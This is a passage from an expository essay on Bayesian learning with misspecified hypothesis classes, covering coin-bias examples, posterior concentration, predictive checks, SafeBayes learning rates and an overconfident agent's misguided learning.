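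Kosoy and Pathak write that finding "a general and natural class" with a grain of truth remains an open problem, despite the progress with reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues seem to have solved the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it, though how natural their solution is depends on whether one accepts that all players consult the same oracle. Demski and Garrabrant add that agents with reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power, so the theory handles agents of equal size but not small ones.

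An agent with incomplete hypotheses can use one that states the rules of the game and leaves the other player's moves unspecified, so its class doesn't need to contain the other player's strategy. In matching pennies, the agent loses nothing by this against a skilled opponent, because tossing a fair coin wins half the time whatever the opponent does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, the worst-case rule leads the agent to defect every time, which guarantees a payoff of 1 per round. Two such agents therefore get 1 each when they could have had 3 by cooperating. To do better, they would need a hypothesis such as "the other player cooperates for as long as I do", and they would have to act on it before their own defections made it useless.

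## A coin whose bias is not on the list

A hypothesis class can more easily contain the truth if some of its hypotheses leave things open. But most learners in practical use have only complete hypotheses, and often all of them are false. In the simplest example, a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or that it lands heads 80% of the time, and gives each a weight of one half. The coin actually has some other bias.

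A head is four times as likely under the 0.8 hypothesis as under the 0.2 hypothesis, and a tail is four times as likely under the 0.2 hypothesis. Each head therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails the odds are $4^{h-t}$, so they depend only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails.

### A true bias of 0.6

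If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, the log odds in favour of 0.8 change on average by

$$0.6\ln 4 - 0.4\ln 4 = 0.2\ln 4 \approx 0.277$$

nats per toss. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, so this is 0.4 bits.) A hundred tosses with 60 heads give odds of $4^{20}$, or about a trillion to one. The learner grows certain that the coin has a bias of 0.8 and goes on predicting 80% heads for ever.

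The KL divergences give the same rate. Predicting with 0.8 takes an extra 0.151 bits per toss and predicting with 0.2 takes an extra 0.551, a difference of 0.4 bits.

Learning has made this learner's predictions worse. Before the first toss, it gave heads a probability of 50%, which would lose 1 bit per toss, only 0.029 bits more than predicting with the coin's true bias. Now it loses 1.12 bits per toss. The regret bound doesn't prevent this, because neither hypothesis on the list predicts well.

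### A true bias of 0.5

With a fair coin, both hypotheses fit equally badly, and the log odds follow a random walk with no drift. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds by 4. After 100 tosses, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of 10, and a lead of 10 for either side gives odds of $4^{10}$, about a million to one. The lead is at least that large in 37% of runs. The median lead is 6, which gives the learner odds of 4,096 to one in favor of a false value.

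| Tosses | Odds at a lead of one standard deviation | Chance that the learner is at least 99% sure of one bias | Average number of changes of favourite so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{6}$ to 1 | 76% | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | $10^{60}$ to 1 | 98% | 39 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{602}$ to 1 | 99.8% | 398 |

The learner switches between the two biases less and less often, so it tends to hold each wrong conviction for longer, but it never stops switching. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, work through the same example with biases of 0.25 and 0.75, and note that no choice of prior weights prevents the switching. The weight on each bias comes arbitrarily close to both 1 and 0 infinitely often.

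The tie has to be exact. If the true bias is 0.51, the lead of heads over tails grows by an average of 0.02 per toss. After 10,000 tosses the average lead is 200, which is twice the lead's standard deviation. So the learner eventually becomes permanently certain that a nearly fair coin lands heads 80% of the time.

### Where the weight goes

The example of endless switching comes from Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Berk proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the best-fitting hypotheses, a set he called the asymptotic carrier. If there are several, the posterior need not converge to any fixed division of the weight among them.

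Esponda and Pouzo give a modern version for hypotheses indexed by finitely many numbers. It has four conditions:

- The observations are independent and all come from the same distribution.
- The possible values of those numbers form a closed and bounded set, and each hypothesis's predictions vary continuously with them.
- The ratio between a hypothesis's probabilities and the true ones stays within limits that are finite on average. This excludes, for example, a two-headed coin when the real coin sometimes lands tails.
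- The prior density is above some positive minimum everywhere in the set.

If a closed set of hypotheses contains none of the best-fitting ones, its posterior weight after $n$ observations is at most roughly $e^{-n\rho}$. Here $\rho$ is how much worse the best hypothesis in the set fits than the best overall, in nats per observation. For the coin with a true bias of 0.6, $\rho$ is the 0.277 from before. The proof uses the law of large numbers, by which each hypothesis's average log loss converges to its expected value.

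Some classes, such as all smooth curves through a cloud of points, are too large to describe with a finite list of numbers. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior can still gather near the best-fitting hypothesis in such classes, again for independent observations from one distribution. The result requires that the smallest KL divergence be finite and that the prior put enough weight close to the hypothesis that attains it. The class also must not be too rich. Roughly, a limited number of convex sets must cover the rivals at any given distance from the best fit, and the data must be able to distinguish each set from the best fit. The prior weight and the number of sets together determine how fast the posterior concentrates around the best fit.

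*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives two counterexamples showing that prior weight near the best fit is not enough by itself. A learner that doesn't meet these conditions can fail even to reach its best-fitting hypothesis. The theorems also assume that the learner's actions don't affect the data.

A false class can still give the right answer to the question someone cares about. In one application in Kleijn and van der Vaart, a learner fits a curve and wrongly assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. Under suitable conditions, it still finds the true curve. The two-bias learner can't get the right answer this way, because it estimates only the coin's bias, and the true bias is not on its list.

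### Certainty without closeness

The learner's confidence depends on how much better one hypothesis fits the data than the other, not on how well either one fits. Four different coins illustrate this.

| True bias | Extra loss from predicting with 0.8 | Extra loss from predicting with 0.2 | Average growth in log odds for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.322 bits | 0.322 bits | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.151 bits | 0.551 bits | 0.4 bits per toss |
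| 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 bits | 1.2 bits per toss |
| 1 | 0.322 bits | 2.322 bits | 2 bits per toss |

The 0.8 hypothesis fits a fair coin and a two-headed coin equally badly. The learner never settles on 0.8 with the fair coin, but after ten tosses of the two-headed coin it gives odds of a million to one in favor of 0.8. It also becomes convinced that the bias is 0.8 faster with the two-headed coin than with a coin whose bias really is 0.8.

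When the class is a continuous range of values, the posterior also has a width, which people read as an error bar. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that for smooth classes with finitely many parameters, this error bar is centred correctly for estimating the best-fitting value but generally has the wrong width. To apply one of the paper's examples to a thermometer, suppose a learner assumes that readings scatter around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 1 degree, when the actual standard deviation is 3. After 900 readings, its 95% interval is the average plus or minus 0.065 degrees, when it should be plus or minus 0.196. The narrower interval contains the true temperature only 49% of the time.

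The *sandwich correction* repairs the width by using the scatter that the data actually show. With one unknown, the posterior's variance is about $V^{-1}/n$, where $V$ measures how sharply the expected log loss curves upwards on either side of the best-fitting value. The corrected variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,V^{-1} J\, V^{-1}$$

where $J$ is the variance, from one observation to the next, of the slope of the log loss at that value. If the class contains the truth, $J$ equals $V$ and the correction changes nothing. For the thermometer $V$ is 1 and $J$ is 9, so the variance goes from $1/n$ to $9/n$. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, shows that, with enough data, inferences about the best-fitting value generally have a lower average loss if the learner replaces its posterior with a normal distribution of the corrected width.

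But the corrected interval still estimates the best-fitting value. If the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, the interval narrows around the wrong temperature, just as the uncorrected one does. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, study when a Bayesian should believe that the best-fitting value and the true value coincide. The priors that lead to this belief treat the model's error as negligible, and small changes to those priors can overturn the result.

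Andrews and colleagues propose a wider interval for cases with more measurements than unknowns. Suppose three thermometers in the same room average 14, 15 and 19 degrees over so many readings that chance errors no longer matter. The best-fitting temperature is 16, and the sandwich interval around it has shrunk almost to nothing. The proposed interval stays wide because its width is proportional to how much the thermometers disagree. It contains the true value with the stated probability on average, under priors for which the combined error is equally likely to point in any direction. If all three thermometers read 2 degrees too high, they would agree with one another and the interval would miss the true temperature.

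### Counting the heads

The two-bias learner's mistake is easy to detect without a third hypothesis. If the bias were 0.8, a hundred tosses would give about 80 heads, and the probability of 60 or fewer would be about 1 in 280,000. The log loss also reveals the mistake, unlike in the case of the two-headed coin. A learner certain of 0.8 expects to lose 722 bits on a thousand tosses but loses about 1,122.

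Statisticians call this kind of comparison a *posterior predictive check*. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) traces it to Irwin Guttman in 1967 and Donald Rubin in 1984. The analyst draws a hypothesis from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. The analyst then chooses a feature $T$ of the data, such as the number of heads, and calculates how often $T$ is at least as extreme in the simulated data as in the real data. Gelman, Meng and Stern argued in 1996 that any meaningful Bayesian analysis should at least check whether the model gives a reasonable summary of the data.

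The choice of feature matters, and a single number can mislead. Suppose a fair coin has given the learner exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses, so its two hypotheses are equally probable. Half of the simulated records then have about 80 heads and half have about 20. A simulated count exceeds the real one half the time, which looks like a perfect fit. Yet only about 1 simulated record in 70 million has between 45 and 55 heads. A graph of the simulated counts would make the problem obvious. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend such graphs and describe social network models with the same fault. The models matched the observed averages by mixing two kinds of network, neither of which looked like the real one.

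### Whether checking is Bayesian

Gelman and Shalizi argue that these checks lie outside Bayesian updating. They distinguish the scientist from the "Bayesian agent", a fictional learner that has a prior and learns only by Bayes' rule. The agent can never learn a truth that its prior left out, yet it is certain that it will find the truth. The scientist, at least in social science, knows that every model on the list is false and has to find out whether a model's errors matter.

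Bayes' rule cannot update the agent's weight on a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", because nobody knows what probability that hypothesis assigns to 60 heads. A check avoids this difficulty because it can reject a model even when no replacement is known. Around 1900, physicists knew from the orbit of Mercury, among other things, that something was wrong with Newtonian physics, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

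The essay also draws on Gelman's research with Gary King on the effects of redrawing electoral districts in American states. They started with the usual model, in which redistricting shifts the partisan bias of a legislature by a constant amount. A graph showed that the lines for redistricted and other states had different slopes, which the model did not allow. In their new model, the main effect of redistricting was to reduce partisan bias, whichever party the bias had favored.

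In his reply, *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, Kruschke (2013) agrees that someone has to check whether the least bad hypothesis is any good, but he objects to abandoning Bayesian methods to do so. He suggests that when a person notices a curve in a graph, the brain may itself be doing Bayesian inference over a large stock of familiar patterns. He also argues that once the person has noticed a pattern, they should add it to the model and estimate it, because tests without an alternative are hard to interpret.

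Kruschke's example has 50 points that visibly bend upwards away from a fitted straight line. A check designed to detect the bend gives a probability of 0.116, which is too high to reject the line. An analyst who wanted a different result could try checking another feature. When Kruschke adds a curvature term, its coefficient is 0.231 (95% interval 0.201 to 0.258), so the bend is real.

The same repair works for the coin. A learner that had given a bias of 0.6 a weight of $2^{-20}$ would prefer it to 0.8 after about 130 tosses. So Kruschke seems right that Bayesian estimation is the better tool once somebody has thought of the missing hypothesis. But, as with Putnam's scientists, somebody outside the learner has to supply that hypothesis. A brain that does Bayesian inference over patterns is only a second learner, with a larger hypothesis class that also has gaps.

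Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, share the criticism of the usual story but want to keep more of the Bayesian theory. They would still use posterior probabilities to compare models, but would treat them as relative. This suits the coin well, because odds of a trillion to one are correct as a comparison of 0.8 with 0.2, and are wrong only if someone reads them as the probability that the bias is 0.8.

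Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, concede that Kruschke may be right that a check could be a Bayesian calculation, but ask how an artificial intelligence would do it. They think inference would be no problem for such a program, and they can just about imagine it expanding its models from an alphabet of parts. But they don't see how it would judge whether simulated and real data look different without a "homunculus" inside it to look at them.

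A program needs no homunculus for the two-bias coin, because it can compare its log loss with the loss it expected. That comparison misses some patterns, though. If the tosses alternate (101010...), a learner that assumes a fair coin has exactly the log loss it expects, and the right number of heads. Counting how often a toss repeats the one before would expose the pattern, since a thousand fair tosses contain about 500 repeats and this sequence has none. But a person or another program would have to come up with that check and add it to the program.

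## A regression that gets worse with more data

The learner with two coin biases never finds the truth, but when one of its hypotheses is better than the other, it finds the better one. Theorems guarantee this for small or well-behaved classes. With a larger class, a learner can fail to find its best hypothesis, and more data can make the problem worse.

Grünwald and Langford proved this for *classifiers* in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (2007). A classifier is a rule that predicts a yes-or-no label, such as whether an email is spam, from some features.

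### One good classifier and countless bad ones

In their construction, each example has infinitely many features, all 0 or 1, and each classifier predicts that the label equals one particular feature. One good classifier is wrong on 20% of examples, and all the others are bad. Every bad classifier is right on easy examples, but on a hard example each one is right or wrong with equal probability, independently of the rest. If 70% of examples are hard, each bad classifier is wrong 35% of the time.

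Bayes' rule requires hypotheses that give probabilities, so the learner pairs each classifier with an error rate $\theta$ and assumes that the classifier is wrong with probability $\theta$ on every example. This conversion is standard, and all three Bayesians to whom Grünwald and Langford described the problem chose it.

Of the first 100 examples, about 70 are hard. Each bad classifier has a $2^{-70}$ chance of getting all the hard ones right, so about one of the first $2^{70}$ bad classifiers will. That classifier gets the whole sample right, while the good classifier makes about 20 mistakes.

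The perfect classifier is far down the list, so its prior weight is tiny. Suppose the good classifier has a prior of one half, and the bad ones share the other half in groups. Group $a$ contains $2^a$ classifiers and gets a fraction $1/(a(a+1))$ of that half. The table shows the total bits needed to pick out a classifier under this prior and to say which examples it got wrong. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the classifier with the lower total has the higher posterior.

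| Examples | Good classifier, wrong on 20% | Bad classifier with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 bits | 83 bits |
| 1,000 | 718 bits | 720 bits |
| 10,000 | 7,214 bits | 7,027 bits |
| 100,000 | 72,186 bits | 70,033 bits |

With 100 examples, the learner favours the good classifier. With 100,000, it favours a bad one by odds of about $2^{2150}$ to one, even though that classifier will be wrong on half of the hard examples to come. After the bad classifier makes a few mistakes, another bad one has a better record, so the learner keeps switching from one bad classifier to another.

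In general, if the best classifier has error rate $\mu$, the error rate of the most probable classifier can settle at any value from $\mu$ up to, but not including, $H(\mu)/2$. Here

$$H(\mu) = \mu\log_2\frac{1}{\mu} + (1-\mu)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\mu}$$

is roughly the number of bits per example needed to record the mistakes. When the best available error is 20%, the learner can therefore stay near 36% however much data arrives.

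That figure is for a learner that picks a single classifier. Grünwald and Langford prove a smaller gap for a learner that averages all its hypotheses. In their modified problem, 40% of examples are hard. The good classifier now does no better than a coin toss on the hard examples but is always right on the easy ones. The bad classifiers all make the same mistake on just under 10% of the easy examples, so averaging doesn't correct it. The averaging learner's error can then approach 25.9%. In a 2004 version, Grünwald and Langford stated the 36% limit for this learner too, but left out details of the proof. In 2007 they wrote only that they "strongly suspect" it.

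They also give an upper bound, which follows from the regret bound. Whenever the averaging learner makes a mistake, it gave the right label a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least 1 bit. Its log loss averages at most about $H(\mu)$ bits per example, so its error rate, averaged over time, can't stay above $H(\mu)$. If the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the bound is 72%, which is worse than guessing. The bound is better than guessing only if the best classifier is wrong less than 11% of the time.

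### What the failure needs

The hypothesis class is wrong about the modified problem because the good classifier's mistakes all occur on hard examples, while every hypothesis makes mistakes equally likely on all examples. Grünwald and Langford show that the learner can fail even when this discrepancy is arbitrarily small, as measured by the KL divergence between the true distribution and the best-fitting hypothesis. The result holds even if someone draws the best classifier at random from the learner's own prior, so a badly chosen prior doesn't explain the failure.

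The failure needs an infinite class and a prior that falls off slowly, with the $k$th classifier getting a weight of roughly $1/k$. If the weights fall as $1/k^2$, the limit for the most probable classifier is $H(\mu)/4$. When the best error is 20%, this limit is only 18%, so the argument no longer shows a failure. When the best error is 1%, the learner's error can still stay near 2%. With a finite list of $n$ classifiers, the learner eventually recovers, but it can do badly until it has seen about $\log_2 n$ examples.

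Another method succeeds with the same prior and the same data. It chooses the classifier $c$ with the smallest value of

$$\hat e(c) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(c)} + \ln m}{2m}}$$

where $\hat e(c)$ is the classifier's error rate on the $m$ examples so far and $P(c)$ is its prior weight. After 100,000 examples, the good classifier scores 0.21 and the bad one with a perfect record scores 0.49. Grünwald and Langford prove that this method's error approaches the best available on every such problem. So the learner had the information it needed, and lost it by turning error rates into probabilities and applying Bayes' rule.

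They agree that nobody is likely to meet this exact problem in practice. A later example is much closer to ordinary statistics.

### Half the points exactly on the curve

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) had a Bayesian learner fit a curve to points. A fair coin flip determines how each point is generated. On heads, $x$ is a random number between $-1$ and $1$, and $y$ is normally distributed noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly $(0,0)$. The right curve is therefore the flat line $y=0$.

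The learner considers polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50, and all its hypotheses assume that the noise has the same spread at every $x$. These hypotheses are all false, because there is no noise at $x=0$. But the class includes the flat line, which has plenty of prior weight. The flat line combined with the right average noise level is the best-fitting hypothesis and has the smallest squared error.

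After 100 points, about half of them at $(0,0)$, the learner's average curve is correct at $x=0$ but swings well away from the flat line elsewhere. The points at $(0,0)$ cause this error, even though they lie exactly on the curve the learner is trying to learn. If it ignores them, it does very well.

The main experiment replaces the polynomials with up to 50 input variables, of which only four affect the output. In about half the cases, all the inputs and the output are zero. In the rest, the noise has a variance of 1/20, so the smallest possible mean squared error across all cases is 1/40. Over 30 runs, the standard Bayesian learner's squared error, averaged over time, was about three times this minimum until about 100 observations. As data came in, the posterior moved to models with more and more variables. The learner was also overconfident, predicting smaller errors than it made.

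Grünwald and van Ommen repeated the experiment with a correct noise model, removing the easy cases and setting the noise variance to 1/40 throughout. The learner then did well on every measure. Raising the number of variables from 50 to 100 made almost no difference in this control, but with the wrong noise model it made the learner take much longer to recover. This suggests that a learner with the wrong noise model would never recover if there were no limit on the number of variables. In the journal version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) say they have not proved this.

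The effect weakens but doesn't disappear if the easy points have a little noise. It isn't limited to Bayesian methods. Two common criteria for choosing a model, AIC and BIC, also had severe problems on the same data, as did several forms of cross-validation, which scores models on data held back from the fitting.

### How a bad curve gets a good score

The regret bound still holds here, so the learner's total log loss can't be much worse than that of the flat line. For any single hypothesis with noise variance $\sigma^2$, log loss and squared error are closely related:

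$$\text{average log loss} = \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{2\sigma^2} + \frac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

A single hypothesis with nearly the best log loss therefore has nearly the best squared error. But the learner predicts with a mixture of hypotheses, and the formula doesn't apply to mixtures.

A polynomial with around 50 coefficients can pass close to around 50 noisy points. It can then be paired with a very low noise estimate, which greatly improves its score at every easy point. Without the easy points, the penalty for the extra coefficients would roughly cancel the improvement in fit. Similarly, the classifiers were penalized only for the luck they needed on the hard examples. The number of coefficients probably also explains why recovery began at about 100 observations, since about 50 of those are noisy and further noise is harder to fit.

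The mixture of these curves predicts with a very narrow spread at $x=0$ and a wider one elsewhere. This reflects the real variation in the noise, which no single hypothesis in the class can express, and it improves the mixture's log loss enough to offset a bad curve. Suppose that, in the main experiment, the mixture's standard deviation is the same as the best hypothesis's on the noisy cases and a tenth of that on the easy ones. The mixture then gains $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats on each easy case. An error of $d$ in the curve on a noisy case adds $20d^2$ nats to the loss, so the average of $d^2$ could be as high as 0.115 before the mixture lost its advantage. At that point, its squared error would be 3.3 times the best possible.

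In one run, after about 90 observations, the mixture led the best single hypothesis by more than 30 nats. If a hypothesis in the class is true, the mixture has at most an $e^{-K}$ chance of beating it by $K$ nats, or about 1 in ten trillion for 30 nats, because the ratio of the mixture's probability for the data to the true probability is at most 1 on average. Grünwald and van Ommen call such a lead *hypercompression*, since a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data, and they treat it as clear evidence that the model or the prior is wrong.

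They say that standard Bayesian prediction is fine for someone who only wants a low log loss, as in data compression. Problems arise when someone uses the predictions to make decisions.

Grünwald and Langford illustrate this with three classifiers. On each example, one classifier, chosen at random, is right. The other two give the same answer as each other, which is right half the time. Each classifier is wrong on a third of examples, so the best prediction from any one of them has a log loss of 0.918 bits. An equal mixture that treats each classifier as infallible has zero log loss when all three agree, because they are always right then. When they disagree, the lone classifier is right, and the mixture gives its answer a probability of 1/3. The mixture's average log loss is only 0.792 bits, but its more probable answer is wrong whenever the classifiers disagree, which is half the time.

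The example also shows that adding every such mixture to the hypothesis class would not fix the problem. The learner would tend towards the equal mixture, which has the lowest log loss, and its error rate would be one half instead of one third.

### Turning down the learning rate

Another repair keeps the class and gives the data less influence. The *generalised posterior* raises each hypothesis's probability for the data to a power $\eta$, called the *learning rate*:

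$$w_i(x) \propto w_i\,\nu_i(x)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta=1$ this is Bayes' rule, and with $\eta=0$ the learner never learns. Values in between give the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the learner with two coin biases has odds of about a trillion to one in favor of 0.8, but with $\eta=0.4$ the odds would be 65,536 to one.

In the classification problem with 100,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.4 reduces the penalty for the good classifier's mistakes from about 72,200 bits to 28,900. A bad classifier with a perfect record still has a penalty of about 70,000 bits, which comes from its prior and doesn't change with the learning rate, so the good classifier gets far more posterior weight.

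The 2017 paper has a more general explanation. Write $f^*$ for the true law, and $\tilde\theta$ for the best-fitting hypothesis. Now replace each hypothesis $\theta$ with

$$f^{(\eta)}(x,y\mid\theta) = f^*(x,y)\left(\frac{f(y\mid x,\theta)}{f(y\mid x,\tilde\theta)}\right)^{\eta}$$

For $\theta=\tilde\theta$ the ratio is 1, so the replacement is the true law. In Grünwald and van Ommen's setting, if $\eta$ is small enough, none of the replacements has a total probability above 1. Ordinary Bayesian learning with the replacements is then a realizable problem, so the usual convergence guarantees apply. Its posterior is identical to the generalised posterior on the original class because the terms involving $f^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ cancel, so the learner gets these guarantees without knowing either. However, learning takes roughly $1/\eta$ times as long.

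The learner still has to find a suitable rate. Grünwald's *SafeBayes* method, from 2012, tries a list of them. For each rate it goes through the data in order, and before each observation it computes the generalised posterior from the earlier ones. It then works out the average log loss that hypotheses drawn from this posterior have on the new observation, and at the end it chooses the rate with the lowest total:

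$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[-\log f(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\bigr]$$

A standard Bayesian would average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which gives the log loss of the mixture. That score rewards hypercompression and leads to a learning rate near 1. SafeBayes scores the hypotheses one at a time, so it favours a rate that puts most of the weight on hypotheses that predict well on their own.

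In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4, and its curve stayed close to the flat line. In the main experiments, it did far better than standard Bayes when the noise model was wrong and only slightly worse when the noise model was right. It needed about twice as many observations with the wrong model as with the right one to reach the same error, which is reasonable because half of those observations carried almost no information.

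The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Grünwald's theorem requires a limit on how much the probabilities from any two hypotheses can differ, and models with normal noise have no such limit. The theorem also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one. Of the four versions that Grünwald and van Ommen tried, one was not competitive, and none of the other three was clearly the best. The method is also slow, since 100 observations would need 2,500 posteriors with the 25 rates used in their main experiments.

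SafeBayes also doesn't supply the missing hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that anyone who looked at a plot of their data would probably have chosen a better model. They see the method as useful when the fault is harder to spot, or when a model is wrong in some respects but contains a good enough predictor. In the 2017 paper, they mention several real data sets on which SafeBayes substantially outperformed standard Bayes.

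### Choosing the rate since then

Researchers still don't agree on how to set the learning rate, partly because they have different goals for it. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) makes this point and adds that nobody had yet estimated the rate jointly with other settings of the loss function. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) calls the choice difficult and cites as an advantage that its method works with the rate fixed at 1.

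One could choose the rate to get the error bars right. For the thermometer whose readings scatter three times as widely as the learner assumes, a rate of 1/9 would give the posterior the correct width. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) chooses the rate by matching the posterior's variance to one estimated from how the results change when each observation counts for slightly more or less. But a single rate widens all the error bars by about the same factor, which may be too much for one unknown and too little for another. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) instead proposes a criterion that generalises a measure comparing the slopes of two log probability densities.

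Zafar and Nicholls proposed in 2024 to use the smallest rate at which the model passes a posterior predictive check, a test designed to reveal a bad model. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that this can't work for the standard linear model with normal noise and the usual uninformative priors. If the amount of noise is known, changing the rate changes how far the posterior spreads around the fitted line but not the line itself. The check compares the data's scatter around that line with the scatter the noise should produce, so it gives the same answer at every rate.

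If the amount of noise is unknown, the answer depends on the rate, the number of observations and the number of coefficients, but not on the data. The rate is therefore fixed before anyone collects data, and it is usually the lowest on the list. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, it was 0.1. The resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of new values and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from standard Bayes or from a rate chosen on held-out data.

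Le recommends choosing the rate with held-out data or by calibrating the posterior. The held-out score in Le's simulations is the mixture's log loss, but Grünwald and van Ommen report that cross-validation with log loss "behaved terribly" when they used it to choose the rate. Le's simulated data were normal, heavy-tailed or contaminated, and did not include a cluster of noiseless points. Cross-validation with squared error worked on Grünwald and van Ommen's data, so for someone who wants a small squared error, it seems safer to choose the rate by that score than by log loss.

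## A decision maker whose actions hide its mistake

In the regression problem, the learner's beliefs don't affect the next data point. Many decision makers have more influence on their data. A shop learns how many customers buy at the prices it charges, and a manager learns how people work under the supervision they get. When such a learner acts on a false belief, the results may agree with that belief.

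### Too sure of its own ability

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent that overrates its ability while it tries to learn about something else. In a simple example in their style, output in each period is

$$q = a + f - 0.2\,(e-f)^2 + \text{noise}$$

Here $a$ is the agent's ability, $f$ measures how good conditions are, and $e$ is the effort the agent chooses. Better conditions call for more effort, and the squared term is the loss from choosing the wrong amount. The true values of $a$ and $f$ are both 0, so the best effort is also 0, which gives an average output of 0. Negative values of $e$ mean less effort than at 0. But the agent is certain that its ability is 1, so its hypothesis class combines every $f$ from $-2$ to 2 with $a = 1$ and does not contain the truth.

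Suppose the agent starts with the right effort and keeps it there until the noise averages out. It expected an output of 1 but gets 0. Since it can't doubt its ability, it blames conditions and solves $1 + f - 0.2f^2 = 0$, which gives $f$ a value of about $-0.85$. It then reduces its effort to $-0.85$ and expects output to rise to 0.15. Output instead falls to $-0.15$ because the old effort was right, and the agent concludes that conditions are even worse than it thought.

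| Effort | Average output it expects | Average output it gets | New estimate of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.85 |
| −0.85 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −1.13 |
| −1.13 | −0.13 | −0.26 | −1.25 |
| −1.25 | −0.25 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| −1.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −1.38 |

In the table, the agent fits $f$ only to the data since its last change of effort. A Bayesian would use all its data, which would make the slide slower. Heidhues and colleagues prove that beliefs still converge to the resting point with probability 1, under some technical conditions. One condition is that an extra unit of mismatch between effort and conditions always reduces output by less than one unit, which is true in this example for mismatches below 2.5.

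At the resting point, average output is exactly what the agent forecasts, and the noise around it has the distribution the agent expects, so a posterior predictive check on these data would find nothing wrong. Going back to an effort of 0 would reveal the mistake, because the agent predicts an average output of $-0.76$ there and would get 0. But the agent has no reason to try, because it thinks it already knows the result. Its early records already contain the same evidence, since no single $f$ fits both the output at an effort of 0 and the output at $-1.38$. The agent still can't correct its belief about its ability using Bayes' rule, because it gives zero weight to every hypothesis with a different ability.

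### Higher stakes, larger errors

The agent's conclusion that $f$ is $-0.85$ does harm only because the agent can act on it. If the agent had to keep its effort at 0, it would still reach that conclusion, but its output would stay at 0 and it would forecast that output correctly.

The 0.2 in the formula sets the penalty for a mismatch. The next table varies it to test whether the agent learns better when the right effort matters more.

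| Cost of a mismatch | Final estimate of $f$, effort fixed at 0 | Final estimate of $f$, effort chosen | Final output, effort chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.92 | −1.13 | −0.13 |
| 0.20 | −0.85 | −1.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.24 | −0.83 | −1.67 | −0.67 |

With fixed effort, higher stakes bring the agent's estimate of conditions closer to the truth. The agent thinks its effort is wrong for the conditions. Higher stakes make this mismatch reduce output more, so it explains more of the shortfall from what the agent expected. An agent that chooses its effort thinks there is no mismatch, so it blames poor conditions for the whole shortfall. Higher stakes then make the real output worse and the estimate more pessimistic.

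The final loss can be far larger than the original error. Suppose that $f$ can take any value and that each unit of mismatch lowers output by about 0.9. An agent that overrates its ability by 1 then settles on an estimate of $f$ near $-10$ and produces an output near $-9$.

Underconfidence is much less harmful. In the original example, an agent certain that its ability is $-1$ at first gets more output than it expected, so it raises its estimate of $f$ and its effort. The extra effort lowers output, which pulls the estimate back down, and the agent settles at an estimate of 0.85 and an output of $-0.15$. Heidhues and colleagues show that, for output functions like this one, an underconfident agent's final loss is never more than the amount by which it underrates its ability.

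Sometimes overconfidence does no lasting harm either. If output depended on ability and conditions only through their sum, the agent would infer an $f$ of $-1$. Its error about conditions would cancel its error about ability, and it would choose the best effort. The agent avoids harm here because the data cannot separate the two unknowns, though that usually makes a learner worse off.

Heidhues and colleagues mention what management researchers call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome". A manager who is disappointed with a subordinate supervises them more closely and gives them duller work, then takes their loss of motivation as further proof that they are no good. This is only casual evidence for the theory, since some disappointing subordinates really are no good. A laboratory study, *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, supports the theory more directly. Letting overconfident participants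 experiment and gather new information did not correct their beliefs, and in some cases made those beliefs worse.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

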